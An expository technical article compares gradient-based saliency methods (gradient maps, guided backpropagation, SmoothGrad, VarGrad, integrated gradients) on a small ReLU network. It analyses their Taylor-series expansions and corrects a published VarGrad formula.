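# How gradient-based saliency methods are related: derivatives, smoothing and shared behaviour

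## The methods and one small network on which to compare them

Gradient-based saliency methods are techniques for explaining the output of a neural network. An image classifier, for example, takes an array of pixel values and returns one number per class, but these numbers don't show which pixels mattered. Saliency methods produce an attribution map, which assigns a number to each input feature (a pixel, or one colour channel of a pixel) and is usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. Someone who suspects that a classifier's score for "bird" depends on the blue sky behind the bird can check where the heatmap is bright. How far to trust the heatmap depends on what the method computes.

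All the methods here start from derivatives. Write $S(x)$ for the one output under study, usually the score of one class, and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the input. A Taylor series rebuilds $S$ near $x$ from its derivatives at $x$:

$$S(x+\delta) = S(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j + \dots$$

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes from point to point. "Higher-order" below means order two or more.

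Most of the networks in this literature contain ReLU units, which compute $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A unit is on when $z$ is positive and off when $z$ is negative, and its derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$. A kink is the boundary in input space where a unit switches between off and on. A network of ReLUs and linear layers is linear between its kinks, so its Hessian is zero everywhere except on the kinks, where it does not exist.

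### The small network

Two inputs and two ReLUs are enough to separate most of the methods:

$$S(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At $x = (2, 1)$ the first unit receives 3 and the second receives 1, so both are on and $S = 3 - 1 = 2$. The kinks are the lines $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ and $x_1 = x_2$. The point is about 2.12 from the first line and 0.71 from the second, and these distances will matter when we add noise.

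### Gradient map and gradient × input

The gradient map for deep image classifiers comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*:

$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues motivate the gradient map with a linear model, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of $w_i$ measures how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but its first-order Taylor expansion is a linear model that approximates it near $x$, and the weights of that model are the gradient. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative therefore moves the score a lot. One backward pass (backpropagation from the score to the pixels) computes the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues note that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to Bayesian classification in 2010.

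In the small network, both units are on near $(2, 1)$, so $S = (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$ there. The first input cancels, so the gradient map is $(0, 2)$.

Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of its own feature, giving $x_i \, \partial S / \partial x_i$. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, credit it to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues. The motivation again comes from the linear model, where $w_i x_i$ is the amount feature $i$ adds to the score. But the multiplication can hide pixels that matter. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the product is zero on every pixel of the ball, however much the classifier depends on it. They also warn that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient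 has none.

Here gradient × input gives $(2 \cdot 0,\ 1 \cdot 2) = (0, 2)$, which equals the gradient map only because $x_2 = 1$. At $(4, 2)$ the gradient is still $(0, 2)$, but gradient × input is $(0, 4)$.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation alter the backward pass, so the signal that reaches the input is generally no longer a derivative of $S$. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, built DeconvNet to project the activity of a unit deep in a network back onto pixels. Working backward through the layers, DeconvNet undoes the pooling, applies a ReLU to the signal, and filters it with the transposed weights. Zeiler and Fergus included the ReLU to keep the reconstructed features non-negative, like the forward features.

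Simonyan and colleagues then showed that this procedure matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Let $R$ be the signal that arrives at a ReLU from above, and $z$ the value the unit received on the forward pass. The rules are:

| Backward pass | What it sends on through a ReLU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | $R$ if $z > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | $R$ if $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |
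| Guided backpropagation | $R$ if $z > 0$ and $R > 0$, otherwise 0 |

The last row is the method that Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Striving for Simplicity*. They had trained a network without max-pooling layers, and DeconvNet, which relies on the recorded positions of the maxima, produced poor images of its higher layers. Combining both masks produced much sharper images. The added mask blocks negative signals, which come from units that lower the activation under study.

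In the small network, the backward pass starts with a 1 at $S$, and the two output weights turn it into $+1$ at the first ReLU and $-1$ at the second. Guided backpropagation keeps the $+1$ and discards the $-1$, so its map is the first unit's weights, $(1, 1)$. DeconvNet also gives $(1, 1)$. The two methods can differ only where a unit is off. At $(-2, -1)$ both units are off, and the gradient and guided backpropagation give $(0, 0)$, but DeconvNet still gives $(1, 1)$. DeconvNet gives $(1, 1)$ at every input to this network because its rule does not depend on $z$.

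Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, write that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation both send a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit is on. That is right for guided backpropagation, but for DeconvNet it contradicts Simonyan et al. and Springenberg et al.

### SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad

Smilkov and colleagues started from the observation that gradient maps of photographs look noisy. They took an image, moved it along a segment so short that the two ends look the same to a person, and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives changed considerably. If the gradient at one point is that erratic, they argued, a local average should be more meaningful. SmoothGrad therefore adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_k$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature, computes the gradient map of each noisy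 copy, and takes the mean:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} G_i(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* favours a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies. It also applies this averaging to other attribution maps. Here "SmoothGrad" alone means the average of gradient maps.

SmoothGrad-squared averages the squares:

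$$\mathrm{SGSQ}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} G_i(x + \varepsilon_k)^2$$

It has an odd origin. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call it an unpublished variant, absent from the SmoothGrad paper but the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. (Their printed formula has a sum where their text speaks of an average. The two differ by a constant factor and rank the features identically.)

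VarGrad takes the variance of the same gradients, feature by feature. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, introduced it and thank Jaime Smith for the idea. Since a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, one identity ties the three maps together:

$$\mathrm{SGSQ}_i = \mathrm{SG}_i^2 + \mathrm{VarGrad}_i$$

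For the small network we can work out all three exactly, as the limit of infinitely many noisy copies. With $\sigma = 1$ the first unit receives $3 + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ and the second $1 + \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. Both have variance 2, and the two are independent. The first unit is on with probability $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.983$ and the second with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.760$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. That leaves four cases:

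| Units on | Gradient | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (0, 2) | 0.747 |
| First only | (1, 1) | 0.236 |
| Second only | (−1, 1) | 0.013 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.004 |

SmoothGrad is $0.236 - 0.013 \approx 0.22$ for $x_1$ and $2(0.747) + 0.236 + 0.013 \approx 1.74$ for $x_2$. Squaring the gradients before averaging gives $0.236 + 0.013 \approx 0.25$ for $x_1$ and $4(0.747) + 0.249 \approx 3.24$ for $x_2$. Subtracting the squared SmoothGrad values from these averages gives VarGrad, which is about 0.20 for both features.

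The example uses a noise scale of 1, which is very large relative to inputs of 2 and 1, to make the effects visible. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the same calculation gives a SmoothGrad map of about $(0.01, 1.99)$ and a VarGrad of about 0.01 for each feature. Sampling error also affects the results. With 50 copies and $\sigma = 1$, each SmoothGrad value has a standard error of roughly 0.06.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines SmoothGrad-squared as the square of the SmoothGrad map, although it cites the benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, which squares before averaging. Here the square of the mean would be about $(0.05, 3.04)$, while the mean of the squares is $(0.25, 3.24)$. The square of the mean ranks features exactly as the absolute value of SmoothGrad does, whereas the mean of the squares includes the variance, so a finding about one need not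 hold for the other. From here on, SmoothGrad-squared is always the mean of the squares.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also averages, but along a line and without noise. Sundararajan and colleagues choose a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of features (for images, typically all black), and average the gradient over the straight line from there to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

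In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral. The method satisfies completeness, which means the attributions add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, the difference in score between input and baseline.

Integrated gradients is meant to handle saturation, where the output stops changing as a feature increases. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-input example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient × input, even though raising $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is ½. Integrated gradients therefore gives $2 \cdot ½ = 1$, which equals the whole change in output.

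Our small network shows no such difference at $(2, 1)$. Along the line from $(0, 0)$, the two units receive $3\alpha$ and $\alpha$, which are both positive for $\alpha > 0$, so the gradient stays at $(0, 2)$ and the attribution is also $(0, 2)$. Its entries sum to 2, as completeness requires.

### The results side by side

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 2 |
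| DeconvNet | 1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| SmoothGrad-squared, σ = 1 | 0.25 | 3.24 |
| VarGrad, σ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

A linear score would have been a poor test, because on $S = w \cdot x + b$ most of these differences vanish. The gradient map and SmoothGrad are both $w$, VarGrad is zero, and integrated gradients is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. (In their *Sanity Checks* paper Adebayo and colleagues print half that last value, because of a stray $\alpha$ in the integral. The halved version would break completeness.)

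Some of the agreement in the table is particular to this network. Gradient × input coincides with integrated gradients because the network has no bias terms, so both kinks pass through the baseline and the line from baseline to input crosses neither of them. Gradient × input therefore satisfies completeness here. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that this happens only when the model is linear. That claim is too strong, because this network is not linear. The gradient map and guided backpropagation also each sum to 2, but only by coincidence, since at $(4, 2)$ the score is 4 and their sums are still 2.

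Adebayo and colleagues report a claim that recurs in this literature, drawn from a theoretical analysis by Seo and colleagues, that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order partial derivatives. In the VarGrad row, however, the value at $(2, 1)$ is 0.20, even though every derivative of order two or more is zero there. That variance comes entirely from noisy copies that land on the far side of a kink. So either the claim needs a different sense of "derivative" for ReLU networks or it does not apply to them.

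### Signed or absolute values

A gradient can be negative, and authors differ on whether to keep the sign. Simonyan and colleagues drop it, and for colour images they take the largest absolute value among a pixel's channels. Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the data. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient means evidence for the class. In ImageNet's photographs, the sign depends on whether an object such as a ball is lighter or darker than its background, and absolute values gave clearer saliency maps.

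Whether a comparison uses signed or absolute values can decide its outcome. If two features have gradients −3 and 1, the feature with gradient 1 ranks higher by signed value, but the other ranks higher by absolute value. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad are never negative, so comparing them with a signed SmoothGrad map mixes the two conventions. Adebayo and colleagues found that the choice mattered when they randomised a trained network's weights from the top layer down. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the rank correlation with the original map stayed substantial on absolute values but fell to zero almost immediately on signed values.

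With SmoothGrad, it also matters whether we take absolute values before or after averaging the gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of $S$, while the average of absolute gradients is not the gradient of any smoothed model. In the small network, the average signed gradient for $x_1$ is 0.22 and the average absolute gradient is 0.25.

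### Before or after softmax

Classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns the raw class scores $S_k$ into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Either $S_c$ or $P_c$ can serve as the score to explain, and the gradients differ:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

After softmax, a feature can affect a class's probability even if it influences only the scores of other classes. Let the small network's output be the score of class 1, and add a class 2 whose score is $x_1$. At $(2, 1)$ both scores are 2 and both probabilities are ½. The gradient of class 1's raw score is $(0, 2)$, but the gradient of its probability is $¼\,[(0, 2) - (1, 0)] = (-0.25, 0.5)$. The first input now has a negative attribution, only because increasing it raises class 2's score.

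Simonyan and colleagues give a similar reason for using raw scores, though for a related technique that synthesises an image to maximise a class. They note that one can raise the probability of a class just by lowering the scores of the others. Adebayo and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey also work with the score before softmax. Sundararajan and colleagues, however, define integrated gradients for a function with values between 0 and 1, so the attributions add up to a change in something like a probability.

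Softmax is also curved. A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero between its kinks, but they are generally nonzero after a softmax is applied. We therefore have to specify the output when discussing higher-order derivatives. In the small network, $S$ is the raw score.

### Three kinds of evidence

The next sections cover theory first, then controlled experiments, then observed agreement between maps. A derivation holds for every network that meets its assumptions, but it does not determine how large each term is in a trained model, and the assumptions, especially smoothness, may fail for ReLU networks. Experiments that scramble a network's weights or labels, or delete the pixels with the highest scores, can show that a map fails to depend on something it should. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a map can depend on the weights and still rank the features wrongly.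 Agreement between two maps on real images is the hardest to interpret, because it may arise from related formulas or only from both methods multiplying by the same image.

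## Taylor series: what averaging over noise adds to the gradient

The claim that VarGrad captures higher-order derivatives, which Adebayo and colleagues repeat in an appendix to *Sanity Checks*, comes from a short workshop paper by Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*. Seo and colleagues compared saliency maps from Inception-v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs. SmoothGrad and VarGrad, with 50 noisy copies and σ = 0.025, gave cleaner maps than the plain gradient. Seo and colleagues found no analytic account of why adding noise should help, so they expanded the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original image and worked out the mean and the variance.

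"Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative" concludes that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth and that VarGrad is independent of the gradient. The algebra behind the first conclusion is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The second conclusion holds in a narrow sense. Its supporting formula is wrong beyond the leading term, but the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

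### The assumptions

Seo and colleagues define $S$ as a class score after a squashing function such as softmax. They truncate the Taylor series at some order $l$ and assume that $S$ has $l + 2$ continuous derivatives on a closed ball containing the image and every noisy copy, and that the number of copies $n$ is large.

The last two conditions are in tension because Gaussian noise has no maximum size. As one draws more noisy copies, the farthest tends to lie farther from the original, so the ball has to be larger. Even a few copies need a large ball. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points out that in high dimensions Gaussian noise concentrates near a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so a typical noisy copy lies about 388σ from the original, even though each input has changed by only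 about σ. Whether a Taylor series still works at that distance depends on how fast the gradient changes along the way.

The smoothness condition is harder to defend. In a footnote, Seo and colleagues concede that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable but argue that networks can approximate any smooth function. But two functions can be close in value while their derivatives differ greatly. Adding $0.1 \sin 20x$ to a score changes it by at most 0.1, yet changes the first derivative by up to 2 and the second by up to 40. This section assumes that $S$ is smooth, and the next deals with kinks.

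### SmoothGrad term by term

Start with a single input and write $g$ for the gradient. At a noisy copy, the gradient is

$$g(x+\varepsilon) = g + g'\varepsilon + \frac{g''}{2}\varepsilon^2 + \frac{g'''}{6}\varepsilon^3 + \frac{g''''}{24}\varepsilon^4 + \dots$$

with all derivatives on the right taken at $x$. SmoothGrad averages this over the noise. Since $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ are equally likely, every odd power averages to zero. The even powers do not: $\varepsilon^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$, $\varepsilon^4$ to $3\sigma^4$ and $\varepsilon^6$ to $15\sigma^6$. With infinitely many copies this leaves

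$$\mathbb{E}[g(x+\varepsilon)] = g + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}g'' + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}g'''' + \frac{\sigma^6}{48}g^{(6)} + \dots$$

With many inputs there are also mixed products such as $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. These average to zero too, because the noise on one input is independent of the noise on another. A term survives only if every noise component in it has an even power. At second order that leaves the unmixed second derivatives, whose sum is the Laplacian, $\Delta = \sum_j \partial^2/\partial x_j^2$. The result for feature $i$ is

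$$\mathrm{SG}_i = G_i + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta G_i + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,\Delta^2 G_i + \dots$$

where $\Delta^2$ means applying the Laplacian twice. The correction number $p$ has the coefficient $\sigma^{2p}/(2^p\,p!)$. The theorem in Seo and colleagues looks more forbidding, because it lists a separate term for every way of sharing out an even number of derivatives among the inputs. If we group the terms of equal order, the factorials combine and the Laplacians appear.

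Since $G_i$ is already a first derivative, the first correction consists of third derivatives of $S$:

$$\Delta G_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial^3 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j^2}$$

The Hessian term drops out of the average because it is linear in the noise, which has mean zero. Describing SmoothGrad as gradient plus curvature therefore gets the order of derivative wrong. For example, when $S$ is quadratic, SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient at every noise scale, however large the constant Hessian is.

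In practice $n$ is finite, so the Hessian term cancels only approximately and leaves a random error of about $\sigma\lVert H_i\rVert/\sqrt{n}$, where $\lVert H_i\rVert$ is the length of row $i$ of the Hessian. This error is proportional to σ and the first correction to σ², so with little noise the error can exceed the correction. If $\lVert H_i\rVert$ and $\Delta G_i$ are both 1 and σ = 0.1, the correction is 0.005, but the error with 50 copies is about 0.014. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes 400 copies.

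### The series is the smoothing

Smilkov and colleagues presented their method as smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. Seo and colleagues object that the expansion should then contain a term that corresponds to smoothing, but they find only the original gradient and a series of higher-order derivatives.

Gaussian smoothing replaces a function's value at each point with a weighted average of nearby values, using weights from a Gaussian centred on that point. SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies does this to the gradient by definition. The Taylor series only rewrites this average in terms of derivatives at the centre, so the whole series represents the smoothing, not just some of its terms.

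A function's Laplacian is positive where the average around a point exceeds the value at the point, and negative where it falls short. The first correction, $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta G_i$, therefore raises the gradient in its dips and lowers it at its peaks, at least for variations that are slow compared with σ. The averaging follows the same equation as heat spreading through a solid, with σ² in the role of time.

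Smoothing the gradient also gives the same result as smoothing the score and then differentiating. Let $q$ be the Gaussian density and $S_\sigma(x) = \int S(z)\,q(z - x)\,dz$ the smoothed score. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla S(x+\varepsilon)] = \nabla S_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\, S(x+\varepsilon)]$$

Wang and colleagues prove the first equality in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020). The second follows from differentiating the integral with respect to $x$. Only the Gaussian depends on $x$, and its derivative is the Gaussian multiplied by $(z - x)/\sigma^2$, which gives the factor $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$. In statistics, the equality between the two outer expressions is called Stein's lemma.

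The right-hand side contains no derivatives of $S$, so one could compute SmoothGrad by adding noise to the image, recording the scores, and measuring how each pixel's noise correlates with them. The same map therefore has three correct formulas: an average of first derivatives at many points, a series of derivatives of every odd order at one point, and a correlation that uses only values of the score. Calling SmoothGrad a higher-order method describes the second formula, which is no more fundamental than the other two.

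Zhou, Ma and colleagues could still write in 2024 that the reason SmoothGrad reduces noise was unknown. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, supply the same answer under the name mollification, the mathematical term for smoothing a rough function by averaging. They treat SmoothGrad as a random-sampling estimate of the smoothed gradient, and show that the estimate is unbiased and converges as copies accumulate. A larger σ gives a smoother function, and as σ goes to zero the plain gradient returns. (Their definition requires a kernel that is exactly zero beyond some distance. A Gaussian never reaches zero, contrary to what they write, but it falls off fast enough that the result survives.)

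### A sine wave that the first correction makes worse

A score with one input shows how the full series and its first terms can differ:

$$S(x) = \sin x + 0.1\sin 20x$$

The second part is a ripple too small to affect the score much. In the gradient, $\cos x + 2\cos 20x$, the ripple is twice as large as the slow part. Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad for this situation.

Gaussian averaging is smoothing in the ordinary sense. It multiplies a wave $\cos \omega x$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. With σ = 0.2, the slow part keeps 98 per cent of its amplitude, since $e^{-0.02} \approx 0.980$. The fast part is multiplied by $e^{-8}$, so its amplitude falls from 2 to about 0.0007.

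Now take the Taylor route. Two derivatives of $\cos \omega x$ give $-\omega^2\cos \omega x$, so the series multiplies the wave by $1 - \frac{\sigma^2\omega^2}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2\omega^2}{2}\right)^2 - \dots$, which is the expansion of the same exponential. For the fast part this is $1 - 8 + 32 - 85.3 + \dots$:

| Corrections kept | Factor on the slow part | Factor on the fast part |
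|---|---|---|
| None (plain gradient) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.980 | −7 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.980 | −60 |
| 7 | 0.980 | −215 |
| 18 | 0.980 | 0.84 |
| All | 0.980 | 0.0003 |

With only its first correction, the series flips the ripple's sign and makes it seven times larger. It does not shrink the ripple at all until it has eighteen corrections, and the eighteenth uses the 37th derivative of $S$. Theorem 1 in Seo and colleagues still holds here, but only because its remainder is very large. After one correction, their bound on the remainder is about 34, while the gradient itself never exceeds 3.

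The low-order terms describe SmoothGrad well only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the gradient changes, but SmoothGrad is meant for gradients that change over distances smaller than the noise. Smilkov and colleagues saw the gradient fluctuate along a displacement with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The noise they recommend is 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, which is at least ten times larger on the usual scales from 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. If a real network's gradient fluctuates that fast, the first correction can't be used to predict what SmoothGrad computes.

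The higher-order terms sum to SmoothGrad minus the gradient. In this example, that difference is almost exactly $-2\cos 20x$, so the terms mainly cancel the gradient's ripple and leave its slow part.

The full series does not always converge. It converges for every σ on the two sine waves, but a softmax over two classes is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, and for the logistic function the series diverges at any positive σ. At $x = 0$ the $2p$-th derivative of its gradient grows roughly like $(2p)!/\pi^{2p}$, faster than the coefficients $1/(2^p\,p!)$ shrink. The Gaussian average still exists and is smooth. Seo and colleagues stop at a finite order and keep a remainder, so their theorem still holds, but for such scores adding more terms does not recover SmoothGrad.

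### Smooth in the input, not across the picture

Part of the dispute may come from two meanings of "smooth". SmoothGrad makes the gradient change more slowly as the input image changes, but it does not blur the map by making neighbouring pixels more alike. For example, if a linear score $S = w \cdot x$ has weights that alternate between +1 and −1 from each pixel to the next, its gradient map is the same checkerboard at every input, so SmoothGrad returns that checkerboard unchanged.

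The identity with Gaussian smoothing therefore does not settle why SmoothGrad's maps look better to people. Smilkov and colleagues only conjectured that noisy maps come from noisy gradients, and allowed that the sharper maps might have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently. One can doubt that conjecture, as Seo and colleagues do, and still accept that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient.

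### VarGrad and the rows of the Hessian

For VarGrad we take the variance of the same series instead of its mean. The gradient at $x$ is the same number for every noisy copy, so it contributes nothing to the variance. The first term that varies is the one that SmoothGrad loses, $\sum_j H_{ij}\varepsilon_j$. The noise components are independent with variance σ² each, so

$$\mathrm{VarGrad}_i \approx \sigma^2\sum_j H_{ij}^2$$

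for small σ. The sum is the squared length of feature $i$'s row in the Hessian. It measures how much the derivative for feature $i$ changes when any of the inputs moves, including the other ones. For $S = x_1x_2$ the rows are $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and VarGrad is σ² for both features at every input. The gradient there is $(x_2, x_1)$, so at $(5, 0)$ the gradient map gives the first feature 0 and the second 5, while VarGrad scores them the same.

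SmoothGrad-squared needs no expansion of its own, because it equals the square of the SmoothGrad map plus VarGrad. That identity holds for any number of copies, any σ and any network, including networks with kinks, as long as all three maps use the same copies and the variance divides by $n$. Putting the two expansions into it gives, up to order σ²,

$$\mathrm{SGSQ}_i \approx G_i^2 + \sigma^2\Big(G_i\,\Delta G_i + \sum_j H_{ij}^2\Big)$$

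SmoothGrad-squared is close to the squared gradient when there is very little noise, but with more noise the variance can make up most of it. In the sine example at $x = 0$, the gradient is 3, SmoothGrad is 0.98 and VarGrad is 2.00, so SmoothGrad-squared is $0.98^2 + 2.00 = 2.96$. About two thirds of that is variance, which comes from the ripple that SmoothGrad averages away.

The leading term for VarGrad is also inaccurate at the same point. The second derivative of $S$ at $x = 0$ is exactly zero, so $\sigma^2 H^2$ gives a VarGrad of 0, but the true value is 2.00. VarGrad depends on how the gradient varies across all the noisy copies, and the Hessian at the centre approximates this only if the noise is small. How the balance shifts with σ is easier to see in terms of frequencies. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) takes this approach, which a later section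 covers.

### In what sense VarGrad is independent of the gradient

Adding a linear function $a \cdot x$ to the score shifts the gradient at every point by $a$, and so shifts SmoothGrad by $a$ too. VarGrad doesn't change, because a constant shift does not change a variance. We can therefore choose $a$ to give the gradient at $x$ any value without changing VarGrad. So the gradient's value at a single point does not by itself constrain VarGrad there, and in this sense Seo and colleagues are right. This argument does not use a Taylor series or assume smoothness.

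But they go further and write that VarGrad is not related to the saliency map. That is too strong, since the two maps come from the same network, and the network's structure can tie them together. Suppose the score depends on the input only through one weighted sum, $S(x) = h(w \cdot x)$, as in logistic regression. The gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i h'(w \cdot x)$. Noise changes the weighted sum by the same random amount for all features, so

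$$\mathrm{SG}_i = w_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[h'(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))\big], \qquad \mathrm{VarGrad}_i = w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big[h'(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))\big]$$

The mean and the variance on the right do not depend on $i$. Wherever the factors common to all features are nonzero, the absolute values of the gradient and SmoothGrad therefore rank the features by $|w_i|$, as do VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared.

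For example, take $h(u) = u^2/2$, weights $(3, -1)$ and σ = 0.1. At $x = (1, 1)$, the weighted sum is 2, the gradient is $(6, -2)$ and VarGrad is $(0.9, 0.1)$. Both rank the first feature higher. At $x = (1, 3)$, the weighted sum and the gradient are zero, but VarGrad is still $(0.9, 0.1)$. So we can't predict the gradient's size from VarGrad, but the two agree on which feature matters more wherever the gradient is nonzero.

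Deep networks don't reduce to one weighted sum, but a weaker link between VarGrad and the gradient remains. If all the weights leading out of a feature are small compared with those of other features, its derivative tends to be small at every noisy copy of the input, so the variance of that derivative tends to be small too. In a convolutional network, every pixel passes through the same filters, so this effect can do little to distinguish one pixel from another. How closely VarGrad follows the gradient on a trained image classifier has to be measured.

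### The covariances missing from the printed theorem

Seo and colleagues' VarGrad formula is wrong beyond the leading term. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. In their appendix, they separate the odd-order Taylor terms from the even-order ones. Covariances between the two groups vanish, because the product of an odd and an even power of the noise is odd. But they also omit the covariances within each group, which are generally not zero. For example, $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^3$ are strongly correlated, because they have the same sign and grow in magnitude together.

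A reader can check this on one small case. Let $S(x) = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{x^4}{4}$ and explain it at $x = 0$. The gradient at a noisy copy is $\varepsilon - \varepsilon^3$, with no further terms. Its mean is zero, so its variance is the mean of its square:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon - \varepsilon^3)^2\big] = \sigma^2 - 6\sigma^4 + 15\sigma^6$$

This uses the averages of $\varepsilon^2$, $\varepsilon^4$ and $\varepsilon^6$ from the SmoothGrad calculation. The printed theorem adds only the variance of $\varepsilon$, $\sigma^2$, and the variance of $\varepsilon^3$, $15\sigma^6$. Its remainder terms can't account for the difference, because they come from derivatives beyond the cut-off, and a cubic's derivatives past the third are all zero.

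| σ | True VarGrad | Leading term only | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0094 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 | 0.052 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.484 |

At σ = 0.5 the printed formula is more than four times too large. It is less accurate than the leading term alone in every row, though at σ = 0.1 the difference is too small to show. The covariance that the formula omits is negative here and larger in magnitude than the variance it adds.

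The gap opens at order σ⁴. With that order complete, the expansion is

$$\mathrm{VarGrad}_i = \sigma^2\sum_j H_{ij}^2 + \sigma^4\left[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k}\left(\frac{\partial^2 G_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right)^2 + \sum_j H_{ij}\,\frac{\partial(\Delta G_i)}{\partial x_j}\right] + \dots$$

and the printed theorem lacks the last sum. In the example that sum is $1 \cdot (-6)$, which gives the missing $-6\sigma^4$.

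The mistake does not overturn the conclusion about independence, because the missing terms are all products of derivatives of $G_i$ and none contains $G_i$ itself. But the printed formula is unreliable for estimating how much each order of derivative contributes to VarGrad. Without the covariances, every order appears to add a positive amount, when in fact some contributions cancel.

### Sorting methods by their formulas

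From the two theorems Seo and colleagues built a classification. They ask of each method whether its formula contains a gradient term, a higher-order term, or a multiplication by the input:

| Method | Multiplies by input | Gradient term | Higher-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | no | yes | no |
| Gradient × input | yes | yes | no |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | no |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | yes |
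| VarGrad | no | no | yes |

The classification treats SmoothGrad and integrated gradients differently, although both average gradients at points away from $x$. SmoothGrad gets a "yes" in the last column because Seo and colleagues expanded its average around $x$. They did not expand the average in integrated gradients. The terms such an expansion would contain are derived in the section on that method.

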